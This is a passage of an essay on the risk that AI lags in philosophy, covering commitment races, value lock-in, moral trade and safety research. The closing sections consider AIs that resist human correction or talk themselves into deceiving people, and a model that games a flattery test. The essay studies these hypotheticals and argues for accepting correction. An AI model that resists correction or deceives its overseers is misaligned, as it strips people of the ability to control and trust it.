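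Threats are a good example because they involve decision theory, which Carlsmith also lists among the areas where bad AI philosophy could be catastrophic. Suppose two AIs, A and B, negotiate over 100 star systems on behalf of two groups of people. Each can either negotiate openly or irrevocably commit to fight unless it gets 80 of the systems. A fight would destroy everything.

| | B negotiates | B commits |
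|---|---|---|
| A negotiates | 50 each | 20 for A, 80 for B |
| A commits | 80 for A, 20 for B | Nothing for either |

If B has already committed, A can accept 20 or get nothing. It seems sensible to accept, since A can't undo B's commitment. Two-boxers reason the same way about Newcomb's problem. But if B can predict that A will give in, B has a reason to commit. If B expects A to refuse, B does better by negotiating, and A gets 50. The predictor in Newcomb's problem similarly rewards people it expects to take one box.

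We couldn't learn which policy is right from a simulation, because the result depends on the opponents. An AI that always refuses does better against opponents who predict it accurately, while one that gives in does better against opponents who commit whatever happens. In what Dai calls a commitment race, each side also has a reason to commit before the other, perhaps before it has thought carefully, and if both commit, they lose everything.

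Carlsmith's other cases include early decisions about settling space and about governing a world with very advanced AI. People may be unable to follow the details, and a wrong answer could become permanent or go uncorrected for too long. An AI could also do harm by being much too sure of an answer. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a billion digital beings can suffer, but the AI puts the chance at 1%. Under the better estimate, a safeguard would protect 300 million suffering beings on average, but under the AI's estimate it would protect only 10 million. If the safeguard is justified only when it protects at least 100 million on average, the AI will wrongly reject it.

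Bentham's Bulldog describes a milder possibility, in which we get something like upgraded versions of today's models. They wouldn't solve every philosophical question and would probably leave a lot of value unrealised, but they would make decisions wisely and reflectively. Such an AI might notice that a question is difficult and keep its options open. This would help in many of Dai's cases, though not when a rival has set a deadline.

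### Would people hand power to a bad philosopher?

The reader who asked Dai about economic policy also argued that people wouldn't willingly give power to AIs they knew were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI as a mathematician if they thought it was bad at mathematics. He didn't expect humanity ever to tell AIs to "solve ethics" and then carry out whatever they recommended.

He is probably right about AIs whose philosophy is obviously bad. But an employer can't find out that an AI is bad at philosophy by checking its answers, as it can by checking the AI's proofs in mathematics.

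People also give AIs power for reasons that have nothing to do with philosophy. A company might put an AI in charge of its data centres because the AI is an excellent engineer. If the data centres run digital beings, the AI would decide which of them to copy, pause or delete, even though it wasn't chosen to answer questions about their moral status. So humanity could leave many ethical decisions to AI without telling it to solve ethics.

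Even people who notice a problem may find it hard to take the work back from AI. Christiano told Filan that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who worry about its effects have no attractive alternative. He thinks that if things go wrong, people will probably understand less and less of what is happening, like a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but never finds out why nothing comes of them. He was describing AIs that don't try to do what people want, but dependence on an AI with bad philosophical judgement could be just as hard to end.

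The reader also thought that philosophy that only looks good is one example of a general problem, which is that training can reward AIs for fooling their raters. He would rather work on training AIs to be honest and competent in general. This would help a lot, since an honest AI could tell its user that it doesn't know which argument is sound. But an honest AI can still be wrong, and if it lags in philosophy, it may not know how unreliable it is.

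### Leaving the philosophy for later

If humanity avoids losing control to AIs, it may have plenty of time for philosophy afterwards. The commenter on Dai's essay who expected humanity eventually to mass-produce good philosophy made a comparison with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter thought the first powerful AIs shouldn't attempt this and didn't need to. Carlsmith similarly thinks we have to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path.

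Christiano made a related case to Dai in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a forum post about how AI could learn human values. He rejected the view that people must settle many philosophical questions before they build AI because they will have to lock in the answers then. He tentatively expected the total harm from philosophical mistakes to be modest "over the next subjective century". He also thought, without much confidence, that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed up different fields. He felt more strongly that researchers should treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems.

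A subjective century presumably means a hundred years' worth of thinking and change, not a hundred calendar years. If AI compresses a century of progress into five years, the period in which Christiano estimates that mistakes do fairly little harm would last only five years.

By 2021 he sounded more worried. He told Filan that, apart from misalignment, the risk that scared him most in the early transition to AI was that humanity's thinking about what it wants might go wrong. He said that we don't get many tries at this, that nobody outside the system can tell us to start again, and that people who have gone down a bad path will be happy with where they are. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2016, because a mistake can do little harm for a century and still determine what people want afterwards.

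People can also block later progress in philosophy while they are fully in control. Dai fears that many will lock in their current religious or ideological beliefs to signal their loyalty. A movement might ask its members to have their AI assistants shield them from doubt for the rest of their lives. Members with private doubts might agree because refusing would look disloyal. They would then be much less able to correct their mistakes, even though no AI had taken power from them.

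Caution could also lock in something mediocre. A podcast discussion published by Forethought raised the possibility that this would happen because people rejected AIs' moral conclusions whenever they seemed weird. A conclusion that seems weird may still be right, since opposition to slavery once seemed weird to many people.

As a simple safeguard, a commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggested not acting irreversibly on any philosophical answer. This would prevent permanent harm from bad answers but delay the benefits of good ones. The main difficulty is getting everyone to cooperate, because a group that waits may lose resources to one that doesn't.

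In the same essay, Dai listed five ways in which things could go well:

- People solve all the important philosophical problems and program the answers into AI.
- People learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before settling space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI's help.
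- AIs accept correction from their users, and keep the users who care about philosophy safe until they have solved the problems.

Dai thinks something could easily go wrong with each of them. In the comments, he said it is fairly likely that we will need at least a hundred years to solve the problems.

Rohin Shah, writing about the essay for a newsletter, was most hopeful about AIs that accept correction. He thought this approach might "just work" if enough of the people overseeing the AIs care about philosophical questions. Dai objected that AI might corrupt people's values first, either by accident or because someone uses it to do so.

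Shah was very unsure about deliberate corruption, but saw it mainly as a problem of incentives that policy could address. He thought overseers who worry about accidental corruption of their values could tell the AI so, and it would take care. Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so their AIs will have to obey users, who may be less careful. If the AIs obeyed only their overseers, the overseers would have enormous power, which might corrupt them. An AI's questions might also change the values of the person it asks, as they could in Maria's case.

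Shah suggested that an AI could hold back such questions while it helped people develop a theory of which ones are corrupting. But such a theory is partly philosophy. Dai doubted that AI could help much with metaphilosophy unless people had already made progress on it. Shah saw no reason why people's past neglect of the subject should stop AI from helping.

Returning to premise 4, Shah pointed out that AI makes the problem worse only if it widens the gap between technology and philosophy faster than it would have grown anyway. He guessed that AI might narrow the gap, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophical progress and may have left more room for improvement in philosophy. He also noted that philosophical writing is easy to collect as training data. Dai answered that there is probably at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing, and that experiments keep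 science from going badly wrong.

Neither convinced the other, but Dai agreed that AI might acquire philosophical ability in the same mysterious way that humans did, and Shah agreed that relying on this would be risky. Shah remained optimistic, but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from his newsletter.

Shah's plan to do philosophy later depends on AI being reasonably good at philosophy by the time people need its help, so it is a better reply to someone who doubts that AI will lag in philosophy than to someone who accepts it.

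### Bargaining instead of agreeing

People don't have to agree about ethics to live together. In another forum discussion, a commenter estimated that using a mixture of philosophy and politics to secure 80% to 90% of the future's value would be far easier than securing all of it. He was especially hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less.

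Suppose two groups control 50 star systems each. One wants as many happy people as possible, and the other mostly wants there to be no animal farming anywhere. Giving up farming would be as bad for the first group as losing 2 star systems, and the second would gladly give 10 in exchange for that. If they make this trade, the first group ends up with the equivalent of 58 star systems and the second gets what it wants most, although neither has changed its mind about ethics.

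This is a strong argument. Philosophy also can't replace politics, because even a correct answer is of little use if nobody can persuade people to act on it. Another commenter thinks any method of combining people's preferences needs a partly arbitrary starting point. If so, people will have to negotiate that too.

But a bargain protects only those whose interests somebody represents. If both groups wrongly believe that digital beings can't suffer, neither will give up anything to protect them. The two groups could then make every trade that benefits them both while billions of digital beings suffer. A reader of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* noted that people who divide up the resources and go their own way may also be horrified by what others do with their shares.

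Threats make bargaining harder still. Once the first group knows how much the second hates animal farming, it could threaten to build more farms unless the second pays. The second group needs a policy on threats that prevents this, and finding one is the same decision theory problem that A and B faced.

The 80% to 90% figure is a guess, and it depends on whose values we use to judge the future. The person who gave it worried that Dai had defined the problem so broadly that nobody could solve it, and might then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with serious drawbacks, such as a pause. His opponent in the discussion wanted at least some people to work on metaphilosophy in case our ways of judging such plans are badly mistaken. That request seems modest, and it doesn't require us to give up on bargaining.

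### Does making AI safe require philosophy?

A lag would be more dangerous if it also held back research on making AI safe. Carlsmith thinks this research may need a lot of conceptual work, meaning work that is hard to evaluate by experiment or formal proof. Philosophy in his sense is only part of conceptual work.

Developers can test how an AI behaves when it has no chance to seize power, but they can't safely test what it does when it has one, because a failure could be catastrophic. The AI has to behave well the first time, so someone has to argue from its behaviour in safe situations to its behaviour in dangerous ones. Carlsmith doesn't think AIs need very human-like values or philosophy to help with these arguments, so an AI that is bad at ethics could still help. But if AI lags in philosophy because nobody can check the answers, it may lag in this work for the same reason.

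Much safety research has measurable targets. Suppose developers give a team of AI systems ten known failures to fix, with a test for each. One failure is that a model agrees with users when they are wrong, and the team reduces how often this happens from 40% to 4%. Success on all ten would show that AI can do valuable safety work without solving any deep philosophical problem. It would also count against the idea that people must understand philosophical reasoning before AI can help with alignment at all.

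But people would have chosen the ten failures and designed the tests. A model might pass the test for flattery because it has learned to contradict people more often, whether or not they are wrong. The list would include the way an adviser could steer Maria only if people had first agreed on how to measure it. Good results also wouldn't establish how the model behaves when it has a real chance to seize power.

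Carlsmith expects progress on measurable problems to help with the others, because AIs that are good at experiments could improve the tools people use to evaluate conceptual work.

A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suspected that people could make adequate progress on alignment without resolving every philosophical difficulty. He compared this to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, which makes extremely precise predictions even though, he said, it is still mathematically inconsistent. But physicists know that their theory works because its predictions match their measurements, so the comparison supports optimism about the ten measurable failures more than about the situations that developers can't test.

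How much philosophy is needed to make AI safe may also depend on the approach. Dai told Shah that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach raised problems in decision theory and in how to reason about mathematical claims that haven't been proved yet. Christiano's approach raised different problems, such as what it means for an AI to accept correction. A developer might avoid some of these problems by choosing another approach, but would first have to judge whether that approach is safe.

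### Could better philosophy make AI more dangerous?

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the opposite worry, that an AI much better than humans at philosophy and strategy may see little reason to let them correct it. Carlsmith mentions a similar danger, that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and start deceiving people. If these worries are right, a lag in philosophy might make AI safer for a time.

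But an AI that is bad at philosophy can also convince itself that it needn't be honest, and may do so for worse reasons. An AI that is good at philosophy might see that people can't yet tell whether its philosophy is better than theirs. To them, an AI that has correctly concluded that it should ignore them looks the same as one that has made a terrible mistake. An AI that understood this would have a reason to accept correction even when it was sure it was right.
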